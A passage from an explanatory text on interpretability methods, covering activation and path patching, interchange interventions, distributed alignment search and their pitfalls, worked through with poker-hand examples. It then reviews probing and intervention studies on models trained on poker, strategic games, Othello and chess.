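3. The model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the residual stream at A's last card after layer 20 with the saved clean version. The logit difference is now +1.5.

The recovery is the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs that the patch closes:

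$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{1.5 - (-2.0)}{3.0 - (-2.0)} = 0.70$$

A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The value is negative if the patch pushes the output the wrong way and above 1 if it overshoots. In this example, the winner changes at 0.40, where the logit difference crosses zero. At 0.70 the model therefore names A, although the prompt still shows the 9♠.

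Repeating the third step at every layer and position maps where the relevant information travels. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at A's last card, so a patch there turns the corrupted run into the clean one and recovery is 1. After the last layer, recovery is also 1 for a patch at the final position of the prompt, because the model produces its answer there. Across the layers in between, recovery typically falls at the card and rises at the final position as attention moves the information.

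A researcher can also patch in the reverse direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. If this lowers the logit difference from +3.0 to +0.5, it removes (3.0 − 0.5)/5.0 = 0.50 of the gap. The two directions can give different results because restoring finds activations that are sufficient in the corrupted run, while corrupting finds activations that are necessary in the clean run. Suppose the model stores "full house" at two positions and needs only one of them. Restoring either copy in the corrupted run brings back A's win, but corrupting one copy in the clean run changes nothing because the other is intact. If the model instead needs information from both positions, and the corrupted prompt changes both, restoring one does nothing, but corrupting one is enough to remove A's win.

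Neither direction shows what the copied vector contains. The stream at A's last card may hold the card itself, the fact that it matches the 4♣, and the category. Any of these could explain the recovery of 0.70.

### Path patching

A patched activation can influence the answer through every later component that takes it as input. Path patching tests one of these routes at a time. Wang and colleagues made the technique well known with their circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. In this task, the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

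Suppose that an MLP in layer 20 writes A's category into the stream at A's last card, and that a head in layer 25 reads it from there. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can work out what the head would receive if only the MLP's contribution changed. Leaving out the rescaling step, and writing $a_{20}$ for the MLP's output, this input is

$$h_{\text{path}} = h_{\text{corrupted}} + \left(a_{20}^{\text{clean}} - a_{20}^{\text{corrupted}}\right)$$

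The researcher runs the head on $h_{\text{path}}$ and keeps the inputs of the other components before and alongside it as they were in the corrupted run. The researcher then puts the head's new output into the corrupted run and lets the later layers compute as usual. If A's lead returns, this route carries enough information to restore it. If patching the MLP restores the lead but patching this route does not, the information takes another route, perhaps through an MLP in layer 22.

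Each connection between two components is an edge, and large models have so many that testing each one in its own forward pass is slow. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all edges at once from derivatives. If $m$ is the logit difference and $a$ the activation to replace,

$$\Delta m \approx \left(a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}}\right) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

The derivative describes only small changes, so, like the J-lens, it can miss an effect that depends on switching on a neuron that is currently off. A more accurate version, based on integrated gradients, averages the derivative over several steps between the old activation and the new one.

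### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention tests a stated causal model, a small algorithm whose variables are the proposed intermediate conclusions, such as A's category and B's category. The researcher claims that a certain activation in the network plays the role of one variable. They then run the algorithm and the network on a base input, but replace the variable and the activation with the values they take on a source input. If the claim is right, the algorithm and the network give the same output.

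Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with addition. The base is 17 + 25, where the ones digits add up to 12, so the algorithm carries a one and gets 42. The source is 30 + 47, where the carry is zero. If the source's carry replaces the base's, the algorithm gets 32 for the base. If the researcher has found the network's carry variable, copying its activation from the source run into the base run should also produce 32, which is not the correct answer to either problem.

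The score is the share of base and source pairs on which the two outputs agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\,\mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow X(s)}(b) = \mathcal{N}_{\Pi \leftarrow \Pi(s)}(b)\,\right]$$

IIA stands for interchange intervention accuracy. $D$ is the set of pairs, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, $\mathcal{N}$ is the network, $X$ is the variable, and $\Pi$ is the part of the activation that supposedly represents it. The bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

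The score means little if most transplants should leave the answer unchanged. Almost every random hand for A loses to B's ace-high flush, so if the researcher copied categories between random hands, an intervention that did nothing would match the algorithm more than 99% of the time. For the carry variable, Mueller and colleagues therefore combine random pairs with pairs in which the transplant has to change the answer.

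The part $\Pi$ need not be a set of individual neurons. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains, networks often spread a variable over overlapping directions, so distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a linear subspace instead. If $P$ is the projection onto that subspace, the transplant is

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + P\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

DAS adjusts $P$ by gradient descent until the network's outputs match the algorithm's as closely as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.

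### A sharper card test

The first card test can't distinguish the category from the card, because the clean run contains the 4♠ that makes A win. In a sharper test, A loses in both runs:

| | A's hand | B's hand | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | K♠ K♥ K♦ 4♣ 9♠ | A♥ J♥ 8♥ 5♥ 2♥ | B, flush over three of a kind |
| Source | Q♠ Q♥ Q♦ 7♣ 7♠ | 8♠ 8♥ 8♦ 8♣ 3♦ | B, four of a kind over full house |

The researcher copies the residual stream at A's last card from the source run into the base run. If this state carries "full house" and later layers use it, A's full house now beats B's flush. If it carries only the 7♠, A has three kings, a four and a seven, so B's flush still wins.

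The transplant can't produce the answer "A" by copying the source's answer. A's hand comes first in the prompt, so the state at A's last card contains nothing about B's hand or the winner. Even if it contained the winner, that would be B, because B also wins in the source run.

However, the state might contain only the information that the last card makes a pair. Later layers could combine this with the three kings in the base hand and arrive at a full house. To rule this out, the researcher can repeat the test with a second base hand that has no kings to spare:

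| What later layers use from the copied state | Base with K♠ K♥ K♦ 4♣ 9♠ | Base with K♠ 10♥ 6♦ 4♣ 9♠ |
|---|---|---|
| "Full house" | A wins | A wins |
| Only the 7♠ | B wins | B wins |
| Only "the last card makes a pair" | A wins with a full house | B wins, since A has one pair |

If A wins with both base hands, the state must carry information about the whole source hand. That information could still be counts, such as "three of one rank and two of another", which later layers turn into a category. To find out whether the state carries the counts or the category, the researcher would also have to intervene on the component that supposedly does the conversion.

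If B wins, the model may still represent the category at another layer or position. It may not have computed the category by the chosen layer, or it may already have copied "three of a kind" from A's last card to later positions. A researcher would therefore repeat the test at every layer.

### Swapping one concept for another

Copying the whole residual stream at a position moves everything it contains. A swap changes only two concepts and needs no source run. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues swap with J-lens vectors. For a present concept $s$ and a replacement $t$, they put the two vectors side by side in a matrix and calculate how much of each the activation contains:

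$$V = [\,v_s\;\; v_t\,], \qquad c = V^{+}h$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the best-fitting amounts of the two vectors. If $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$, the new activation is

$$h' = h + V\,(\sigma(c) - c)$$

The part of $h$ at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

In an invented example with three dimensions, "spider" is $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$, "ant" is $v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and the activation is $h = (3.3, 0.4, 2)$. It consists of 3 units of "spider", 0.5 units of "ant" and an unrelated 2 in the third dimension, so $c = (3, 0.5)$. The swap turns this into $(0.5, 3)$ and gives $h' = (2.3, 2.4, 2)$. The pseudoinverse matters because the two vectors are not orthogonal. The inner product of $h$ with $v_t$ is 2.3, mostly because $v_s$ points partly in the same direction, so using inner products in place of $c$ would greatly overstate how much "ant" is present.

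Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The model normally named soccer, but it named rugby when they replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" in its activations. In trials across 14 categories, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

This success is partly guaranteed, because a J-lens vector is by definition a direction that makes its own word more likely. A swap is stronger evidence if it changes a different word in the predicted way. In the question about the animal that spins webs, replacing "spider" with "ant" should change the model's answer from 8 legs to 6, not make it write "ant". For the card hands, "full house" has no single J-lens vector, so the researcher would need a direction from another method, such as a probe.

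### Later layers can compensate

Suppose an ablation removes "full house" at layer 20, but A's lead shrinks only from +3.0 to +2.6. The category may still matter, because the rank counts are still in the stream and an MLP in layer 22 may have used them to compute the category again. McGrath and colleagues described this kind of compensation in 2023 and called it the Hydra effect. When they removed one attention layer of a language model, another made up for part of the loss.

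The best control is to stop later layers from restoring the concept. Gurnee and colleagues did this in a follow-up to their sport experiment. They computed an average activation for each concept and split it into a J-space component, which held 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space components put the new concept among the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainders. Later layers might have produced this 5% by deriving the concept from the remainder and writing it into the J-space. When the team repeated the test with the relevant J-lens coordinates held at their normal values at every layer and position, the effect of the remainder fell to zero.

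In the poker case, the researcher would remove "full house" at layer 20 and keep it out at all later layers and positions. If A's lead collapses only then, the model uses the category but can compute it again. This works only for directions the researcher knows about, so a copy of the category in another format could remain. Holding so many activations fixed can also disrupt the model by itself, so the researcher should do the same with an unrelated concept for comparison.

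Compensation also affects circuits that researchers assemble one edge at a time. Two redundant edges may each seem unnecessary when tested alone, even though removing both would change the answer. Mueller and colleagues point out that tests of single edges may poorly predict the effect of removing several.

### Activations the model never normally produces

Giving a model an impossible activation may produce an answer that is no evidence of how the model normally computes. Zeroing a component is the simplest example. Adding a very strong "full house" vector could also make the model answer "A" by disrupting the comparison rather than by supplying a category.

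Copying activations from real runs reduces this problem because the model produced each copied vector itself. But the combination of vectors can still be one that no ordinary prompt produces. In the sharper card test, for example, the last card's state comes from a hand with three queens, while the states at the earlier cards come from a hand with three kings.

A researcher can measure how much damage the mixture does by transplanting a state that should change nothing. For example, if the base hand is KKK44 against a flush and the source hand is QQQ77, A has a full house before and after the transplant and should still win. Because there are only two possible answers, a damaged model that always outputs "A" would pass the sharper card test. The researcher therefore also needs a mirrored test, in which the first hand belongs to B and the second to A, so that a successful transplant has to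 change the answer from A to B.

### Patches through dormant pathways

Searching for a direction to patch can create an effect that neither run contains, a problem Makelov and colleagues raised for subspace patching. Suppose the activation along direction $d$ is +1 for full houses and −1 for other hands, but no later layer uses it. The activation along direction $r$ is always 0 on normal prompts, but a positive value would make later layers push the output towards A.

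| | Value along $d$ | Value along $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Base, three of a kind | −1 | 0 |
| Source, full house | +1 | 0 |
| Base after a patch along $(d + r)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0 | 1 |

The source and the base differ by 2 along $d$. Projecting this difference onto the diagonal gives a step of 1 along $d$ and 1 along $r$, so the patch activates the dormant direction $r$, and the model outputs A. Copying $d$ alone has no effect, and copying $r$ alone changes nothing because $r$ is 0 in both runs. The patch's effect is therefore misleading evidence that the diagonal carries the category the model uses.

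Wu and colleagues replied that a patch isn't invalid just because it uses directions that later layers ignore. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, accept this point but describe a related problem that doesn't need a dormant direction. They imagine a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. They then add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections. A diagonal between this neuron and the model's normal direction for number can make the subject's gender appear to control the verb. Copying the activation along this diagonal from a sentence about a woman into one about a man changes "is" to "are", although the model never uses gender to choose the verb.

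They call such a combination a parasite feature. They report that DAS finds parasite features in trained language models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. The search used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Sutter and Yao's team concludes that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

The sharper card test avoids the diagonal problem because it copies the entire state at one position. In the table above, this would set $d$ to +1 and leave $r$ at 0, so B would still win. A researcher who needs a learned direction can check it by running the same search for an absurd rule, such as "A wins if the last card is black". If the search also succeeds for this rule, its success with "full house" is weak evidence. Testing on new hands doesn't help, because the diagonal works on those too.

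### Mappings that do the work themselves

DAS searches only linear subspaces. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) remove this restriction. They translate the network's activations into new variables using any reversible function, make the transplant in those variables, and translate the result back. Under five assumptions, they prove that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves the task. The most important assumptions are that every layer keeps enough information to identify the whole input, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activation that would produce it.

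Like a nonlinear probe, a sufficiently flexible mapping in the card example can compute "full house" from activations that only identify the ten cards, and store it in a separate variable. After the transplant, the mapping computes who should win and produces an activation that makes the model give that answer, so the mapping itself has run the poker algorithm.

The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. In Pythia, a family of open models, nonlinear mappings achieved perfect IIA on indirect object identification even when the model's weights were random. In the 410-million-parameter version, an eight-layer mapping scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear mappings came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model.

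According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), the theorem raises an old philosophical problem about what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. If any translation is allowed, every network counts as implementing every algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable.

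The theorem's proof shows only that a suitable mapping exists, not that a researcher could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. The paper describes this mapping as an extreme case of overfitting. Still, the mappings learned in the paper's experiments did well on held-out test examples, so good results on new prompts from the same distribution aren't enough to confirm a trace. Researchers can also keep the mapping simple and apply it to an untrained copy of the model for comparison. However, a linear mapping would miss any variables that the network stores nonlinearly, and researchers have no agreed way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

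### Several explanations can fit

Even with a simple mapping, several causal models may pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that more than one algorithm can align with a single network. In the poker case, suppose B holds the same flush in every prompt. One causal model computes the category of A's hand and compares it with B's, while a simpler one computes only whether A's hand beats a flush. Both predict the same winner after every transplant, so more tests with this flush can't distinguish them.

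To choose between the two causal models, the researcher needs a case where they predict different results. Suppose B holds 8♠ 8♥ 8♦ 8♣ 3♦ in the base prompt. Transplanting a full house into A's hand should leave B ahead, while transplanting four queens should make A win. The simpler causal model, which stores only "beats a flush", can't distinguish these cases because the variable is true for both transplanted hands. If the network picks B in the first case and A in the second, it must carry more information than the simpler model allows.

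The same applies to circuits. On a narrow set of prompts, a route that compares categories and one that merely favours kings could both give the right answers. Changing the ranks while keeping the categories fixed would show how much each route contributes. Experiments like these can rule out particular alternatives, but not an explanation that nobody has thought to test.

### Which methods find the variables

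Mueller and colleagues compared methods on four open models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. Part of their benchmark tests whether methods can locate the variables in stated causal models. For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right answer among the options and then retrieves its letter. In some pairs of prompts, the source and base differ in both the position and the letters. Copying the position from the source into the base should produce the base's letter at that position, while copying the answer letter should produce the source's letter. This separates the two variables, as the sharper card test separates a card from a category.

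Two other tasks involve the carry in two-digit addition and facts about cities, such as which country they are in. The table shows the percentage IIA on Llama-3.1, first averaged over layers and then at the best layer. Sparse autoencoder features come from a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few recognisable directions.

| Method | Position of the right answer | Country of a city | Carry |
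|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 / 91 | 58 / 64 | 54 / 65 |
| Selected neurons | 66 / 73 | 53 / 59 | 47 / 58 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 58 / 65 | 50 / 57 | 38 / 55 |
| Whole vector | 46 / 68 | 47 / 53 | 35 / 45 |

DAS did best overall, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. This ranking somewhat favours DAS, because DAS constructs its directions to maximise the score the benchmark reports. *Parasite Features* also shows that a high score may not reflect a variable the model uses.

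No method located the carry convincingly, and results on Gemma-2, a 2-billion-parameter model, were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable or may represent it nonlinearly. The benchmark cannot distinguish between these possibilities because nobody knows the models' true algorithm.

The other part of the benchmark evaluates methods for finding circuits. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average, and circuits made of edges did better than those made of whole components. Replacing activations with those from related prompts worked better than using averages or optimised constants. However, the evaluation also used related prompts, which favours that choice.

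The researchers did know the correct circuit for one small model, because they had trained the model to implement it. On a scale where 1 means a method ranks every correct edge above every incorrect one, the best attribution method scored 0.81 and random rankings scored 0.44. Exact patching of each edge scored only 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching gave weak results because it tests every edge separately and because it was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples.

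*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a follow-up competition that used the same benchmark. Teams improved on the earlier circuit results by combining several methods or by discarding edges whose effects changed sign between samples. The best method depended on the measure of success.

Only one team entered the competition for locating variables. It added nonlinear functions to DAS during training, which raised the average score for locating the variable for a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70%. For the carry, the team's simpler method scored 53%, compared with 54% for DAS. The team did not submit its more flexible method for the carry. Arad and colleagues warn that nonlinear methods may learn a variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, and call for more controls to distinguish the two cases.

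## Game positions: poker hands, Othello boards and chess

In a game, a short program can compute the intermediate conclusions exactly. The cards determine the category of a poker hand, and the list of moves determines the colour of every disc on an Othello board. A researcher can therefore label any number of activations without error, build two positions that differ in only one way, and work out from the rules how the answer should change after an intervention.

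The networks in these studies take in different things, and two of them are not language models:

| Network | Input | Output | Language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker model the size of GPT-2 small | written records of poker hands | missing symbols in the record | by design, but its only text is poker records |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, gpt-oss 20B | a description of a game in English | next token | yes |
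| OthelloGPT | a list of Othello moves | next move | by design, but its only "words" are moves |
| Leela Chess Zero (LC0) | the 64 squares of a chessboard | a probability for each move | no |
| Maia-3 | the 64 squares and a skill rating | a probability for each move | no |

LC0 and Maia-3 receive the current position directly, with one token per square, so they don't have to reconstruct it from the moves. Any square can also attend to any other, whereas a token in a language model can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

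### A transformer trained on poker hands

In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained an 87-million-parameter network on more than two million computer-generated hands of six-player Texas hold'em. Each player has two private cards and combines them with up to five cards that everyone can see. The simulated players bet according to their estimated chance of winning and random tendencies, such as how often to bluff. The network learned to fill in some symbols that were hidden in the record of each hand. The records did not state hand categories or odds.

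The team then trained probes on each layer to identify the category of a player's hand. On new hands, a linear probe was right about 80% of the time, and a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer about 98%. The nonlinear probe reached this accuracy at layer 0, the earliest layer tested. The probes typically distinguished only four categories. Straights and flushes were too rare in the generated hands to probe, so the results don't cover the flush in the earlier poker example.

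Errors on the rarer categories may also have little effect on the 98% figure. To balance the data, Kamel and colleagues capped every category at the 40th percentile of the category counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the data contain 5,500 high-card hands, 5,000 pairs, 300 two-pair hands and 100 threes of a kind. The cap would be 1,240, and the two common categories would still make up 86% of the 2,880 remaining hands. A probe that missed half of the threes of a kind and nothing else would score 98%. The team's breakdown by category shows that most predictions in each category were correct, but also that a lower cap improved the results for rarer hands such as two pair.

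Another probe estimated equity, a player's chance of winning given their own cards and the visible ones. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with simulated values, so they accounted for about 35% of the variance. The signal was strongest in roughly the first five layers and then faded. Kamel and colleagues suggest that deeper layers keep mainly the information useful for predicting the next symbol. However, the simulated players based their bets on equity, so some information about equity is already in the betting record. The study doesn't compare the probe with a predictor that uses only the cards and bets.

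The paper also offers a mathematical argument for linear probes. Let $b_t(s)$ be the probability of hidden state $s$ after the history $H_t$, and $v_F(s)$ the probability of a future event $F$ in that state. Then

$$\Pr(F \mid H_t) = \sum_s b_t(s)\, v_F(s)$$

For example, suppose an opponent has a strong hand with probability 0.3, and raises 80% of the time with a strong hand and 10% of the time with a weak one. The probability of a raise is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. The prediction is linear in the belief $b_t$, but the network may not store the belief linearly, or at all. The equity result came from a nonlinear probe.

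### What the probe can find at layer 0

A single layer can bring a player's cards together at one token position and start to combine them. But a nonlinear probe, like the earlier one that squares the rank counts, can do the rest of the computation. So 98% accuracy at layer 0 shows that one vector already contains enough information to determine the category of most hands, but not that the network has computed the category.

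The lower accuracy of the linear probe would make sense if the layer contained mainly the cards themselves. Consider these four hands, which all include the same fifth card:

| Three of a kind | Two pair |
|---|---|
| K♠ K♥ K♦ 4♣ 9♠ | K♠ K♥ 4♣ 4♠ 9♠ |
| 4♠ 4♥ 4♦ K♣ 9♠ | K♦ K♣ 4♥ 4♦ 9♠ |

The two columns contain the same cards in total, so a linear probe on the cards alone must make some mistakes, as with the earlier full houses and fours of a kind. It might still get 80% right. Kamel and colleagues don't report this baseline, a test on an untrained network, or a test with random labels. Without these checks, it is hard to tell how much of either score reflects something the network learned.

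A two-dimensional map of the layer 0 activations gives another reason for caution. Hands of the same category tend to cluster together, but pairs split into several clusters, which the team thinks correspond to pairs of different ranks. The network may therefore represent a pair of jacks and a pair of kings separately, without a general representation of "pair" that later layers could use.

The study reports no interventions, although an appendix lists edits along the probe's directions as part of the research programme. We therefore don't know whether the network's predictions depend on the category. Neither this study nor the study of strategic games below ran the test of transplanting a full house from one losing hand into another.

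### Language models in games with hidden information

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, examined three ordinary language models in three kinds of games:

- In repeated matrix games, two players choose A or B at the same time, and a table gives their payoffs. The opponent follows a fixed strategy that the model must infer from past rounds.
- In Generalized Kuhn Poker, each of three players has one card from a deck of 20, and the highest card wins unless its holder folds. There are no hand categories, and the hidden information is the other players' cards.
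- In The Chameleon, every player except one knows a secret word. Each gives a one-word clue, and they then vote on who doesn't know the word.

The researchers trained linear probes on activations at the last token before the model chose its action. They also asked the models directly about the hidden information. The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers for four of five hidden quantities. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers measured how closely the activations matched the model's embedding of each possible word instead of training a probe.

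For the matrix games, but not for Kuhn poker, Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear baseline for Llama 3.1 70B on the information in the prompt, such as the payoffs and past actions. The baseline did almost as well as the probe at estimating how often the opponent plays A, which requires little more than counting. It did no better than chance at identifying the opponent's type or the equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone), and the probe did clearly better at both. The model's layers must therefore have combined the information nonlinearly before the probe read it. A comparison with an untrained copy of the model would still be useful, because random layers also combine their inputs nonlinearly.

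The opponent's type became readable from the activations well into the network. To measure this, the researchers divided the number of bits needed to transmit the type labels alone by the number needed when the receiver also has the activations. This ratio was close to 1 in the early layers, so the activations barely helped there. It peaked at 1.85 at layer 40 of Llama, 1.82 at layer 50 of Qwen3 and 1.20 at layer 20 of gpt-oss. In Llama, the type became much easier to read at around layer 30, and the model's next action became easier to predict between layers 35 and 40. This order is consistent with the model inferring the type before choosing an action, but the evidence is only correlational.

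These results are consistent with the early signal in the poker network. A hand's category depends on a few cards that a single layer can combine, while the opponent's type depends on a history of many rounds and on a comparison with two candidate strategies.

### When the inference takes more steps

Sobotka and colleagues also varied the number of steps needed to identify the opponent's type. In the one-step version, the prompt states a strategy for each type, and the model has to match the opponent's past actions to one of them. The two-step version has separate strategies for red and blue rounds. In the three-step version, the model must first work out each type's strategy from its payoffs. One of their prompts gives these payoffs to the model, and the opponent loses whatever the model gains:

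| | Type 1 plays A | Type 1 plays B | Type 2 plays A | Type 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model plays A | 3.7 | 9.1 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| Model plays B | 8.5 | 4.2 | 8.6 | 0.4 |

At equilibrium, the opponent plays A with the probability $q$ that makes the model's two actions equally good. For type 1 this means

$$3.7q + 9.1(1-q) = 8.5q + 4.2(1-q), \qquad q \approx 0.51$$

The same calculation gives $q = 0.70$ for type 2, so an opponent who has played A in 14 of 20 rounds is more likely to be type 2.

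With the larger models, the probes identified the type more than 75% of the time in the one-step version, but less than 65% in the two-step version. Accuracy in the three-step version was no better and sometimes close to chance. A nonlinear probe's accuracy fell in the same way, which makes it less likely that the models had worked out the type but stored it in a form that linear probes miss. However, the versions differ in more than the number of steps; for example, working out an equilibrium is harder than counting past actions.

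In a separate test, the prompt stated the payoffs in all three versions, and the researchers measured how often the models chose the best response to the opponent's true type. This rate fell from the one-step version to the two-step version, but rose to 94% for Llama and 86% for Qwen3 in the three-step version, where the type was hardest to decode. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may choose directly from the payoffs and past actions without inferring the type.

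The high scores in this version may have a simpler explanation. If the opponent follows a mixed equilibrium like those in the table, both of the model's actions earn the same on average. Against type 2, for example, A and B both earn 6.14, so neither is the better response. Many other payoff tables have an equilibrium in which the opponent always plays the same action. A best response then exists, but the model can find it by looking at any past round. The scores may therefore be weak evidence of how well the models handle several steps.

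### Steering beliefs about an opponent

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the models use the hidden information they represent by adding a multiple of the probe's weight vector to the activations. In the matrix games, they steered towards a different opponent's strategy, and in Kuhn poker towards a higher card in the opponent's hand. They then compared the resulting choices with the models' choices when the new information was actually true.

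In the matrix games, steering moved the choices closer to this target in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss in Kuhn poker and for the models in The Chameleon, the result was close to chance. The models may make little use of their beliefs when they choose an action, or the probe may have found a direction that predicts the hidden information but differs from the one later layers use. Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

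They therefore also calculated the best response to the strategy that the probe had decoded. This response earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of the matrix games. For Llama, it achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement over the model's play. The comparison involves no intervention, so it doesn't depend on whether later layers use the probe's direction. But a linear baseline could estimate the opponent's strategy almost as well from the prompt, and a player who counted the opponent's past actions would probably also have beaten the models. The result shows that the models play badly given the information they have, but not that they form an accurate belief and then ignore it.

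Part of the problem is that Llama is biased toward the letter A. It often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response, but was much less confident when the best response was B. The bias toward A remained when the researchers listed B first. Stating the decoded strategy in the prompt reduced the bias.

### Reconstructing an Othello board

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. OthelloGPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2022, has eight layers and 25 million parameters. It learned to predict the next move from 20 million games of random legal moves, without board states as input. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the probability the model gives to illegal moves rises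 during a game to only about 7% near the end.

OthelloGPT can't follow a whole game as a person would, by updating the board after each move. Which discs change colour on move 20 depends on the board after move 19. If the network finishes computing that board at layer 5, the result is available at the position for move 20 only from layer 6 onward. Each further move would need at least one more layer, and the network would soon run out. It must therefore compute the boards for all moves in parallel, using incomplete versions of the earlier ones.

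Researchers who analysed OthelloGPT in 2024 found that it relies at least partly on many local rules. For example, one neuron in layer 1 becomes active when the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It then shifts the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards the colour of the player who has just moved. This update is reasonable because the move may have trapped the discs on B4 and C4 between A4 and a disc on D4. If the move trapped discs in another direction instead, the update is wrong, but later layers usually correct it.

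Probe readings for individual squares change back and forth in the early layers, and they mostly settle around layer 5. The network computes which moves are legal mainly in the last two layers, although the logit lens shows some sign of legal moves much earlier.

Attention contributes information from earlier moves. Some heads attend mostly to moves by the player whose turn it is, and others to moves by the opponent. These heads appear to copy disc colours from earlier positions, especially those where a disc has just changed colour. A simple model of this copying, based on a few probe directions, reproduced about 82% of the colour readings after the attention modules.

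In the later layers, hundreds of neurons respond almost perfectly to board patterns that make a particular move legal. Removing them in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of that move by an average of only 1.5%. Removing similar neurons in the last layer raised the probability by 15%. These last-layer neurons may help even out the probabilities of the legal moves, since moves in the training games were chosen at random from the legal ones.

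The local rules are not yet a full explanation. A later experiment was designed to find all the neurons that flip discs in a given situation. It kept the candidate neurons and replaced the others in the layer with their average activations. In most layers, this predicted the flips no better than replacing every neuron. The experiment may have used the wrong rules, or the network may spread each rule over many neurons that also serve other purposes.

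### Editing the board

Kenneth Li and colleagues tested whether OthelloGPT uses the board it represents. They changed the activations until the probe gave a different colour for a chosen disc and then let the remaining layers run. The predicted moves changed to fit the new board.

For example, suppose the player to move has a disc on C4, the opponent has one on D4, and E4 is empty. Playing E4 is legal because it traps the disc on D4. If an edit to the activations changes D4 to the player's own disc, E4 no longer traps anything in that row, so the model's probability for E4 should fall unless the move traps discs in another direction. The list of moves in the input still implies the original board, so a change in the predicted moves must come from the edited activations.

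The early experiments needed nonlinear probes to read the board. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues showed that linear probes work if the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. No linear probe can compute this from a direction for "mine" and another for whose turn it is. The earlier linear probes failed because they were trained to predict color, which the network doesn't represent directly. The gap between linear and nonlinear probes in the poker study could have a similar cause.

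Even a readable board and almost perfect predictions don't guarantee that a network has learned the game. Cao and colleagues discuss a study by Vafa and colleagues of a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games. When two openings lead to the same board, the same moves are legal, but this version sometimes predicted a move after one opening and rejected it after the other. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games became invalid. The version trained on random games did not show this inconsistency. Random games contain many more unusual positions, so associations with familiar openings are less useful.

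Cao and colleagues looked for signs of three kinds of rule violation in the activations after layer 5: moves to occupied squares, moves that trap no discs, and moves legal only for the other player. Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish these kinds of violation. The directions for "legal" and "illegal" were roughly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.83, where −1 would be exactly opposite.

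They also tried a detector that needs no labels. It measures how far the activations move from one turn to the next and compares the turns before a given move with those from that move onward. Given one illegal and one legal move, the detector scored the illegal one higher about 68% of the time. This rose to about 75% when they applied the detector to features from one type of sparse autoencoder. They leave for future work whether changing these activations would make OthelloGPT choose an illegal move, so the evidence that the network uses its internal state is stronger for disc colours than for move legality.

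### Looking ahead in chess

In 2024, Karvonen trained a language model on written lists of chess moves and found a similar representation of the board. Linear probes could recover the positions of the pieces and estimate the players' skill. Editing the board representation changed the moves the model predicted.

The chess engine LC0 receives the board as input, so its intermediate conclusions concern what could happen next. It normally combines its neural network with a search through possible moves, but the network alone plays at grandmaster level. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues asked whether the network considers future moves without that search. They chose puzzles in which the best first move depends on a good follow-up, and changed each position slightly so that the first move was no longer best. They then copied the activations at one square from the changed position into the original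 run and measured how much less likely the network was to choose the right move.

Most squares had little effect, but in the middle layers the destination of the player's move after next was often important. Some attention heads carried information from the squares of future moves back to those of the immediate move. A probe could also predict the player's move after next with 92% accuracy in positions where the network found a single best line.

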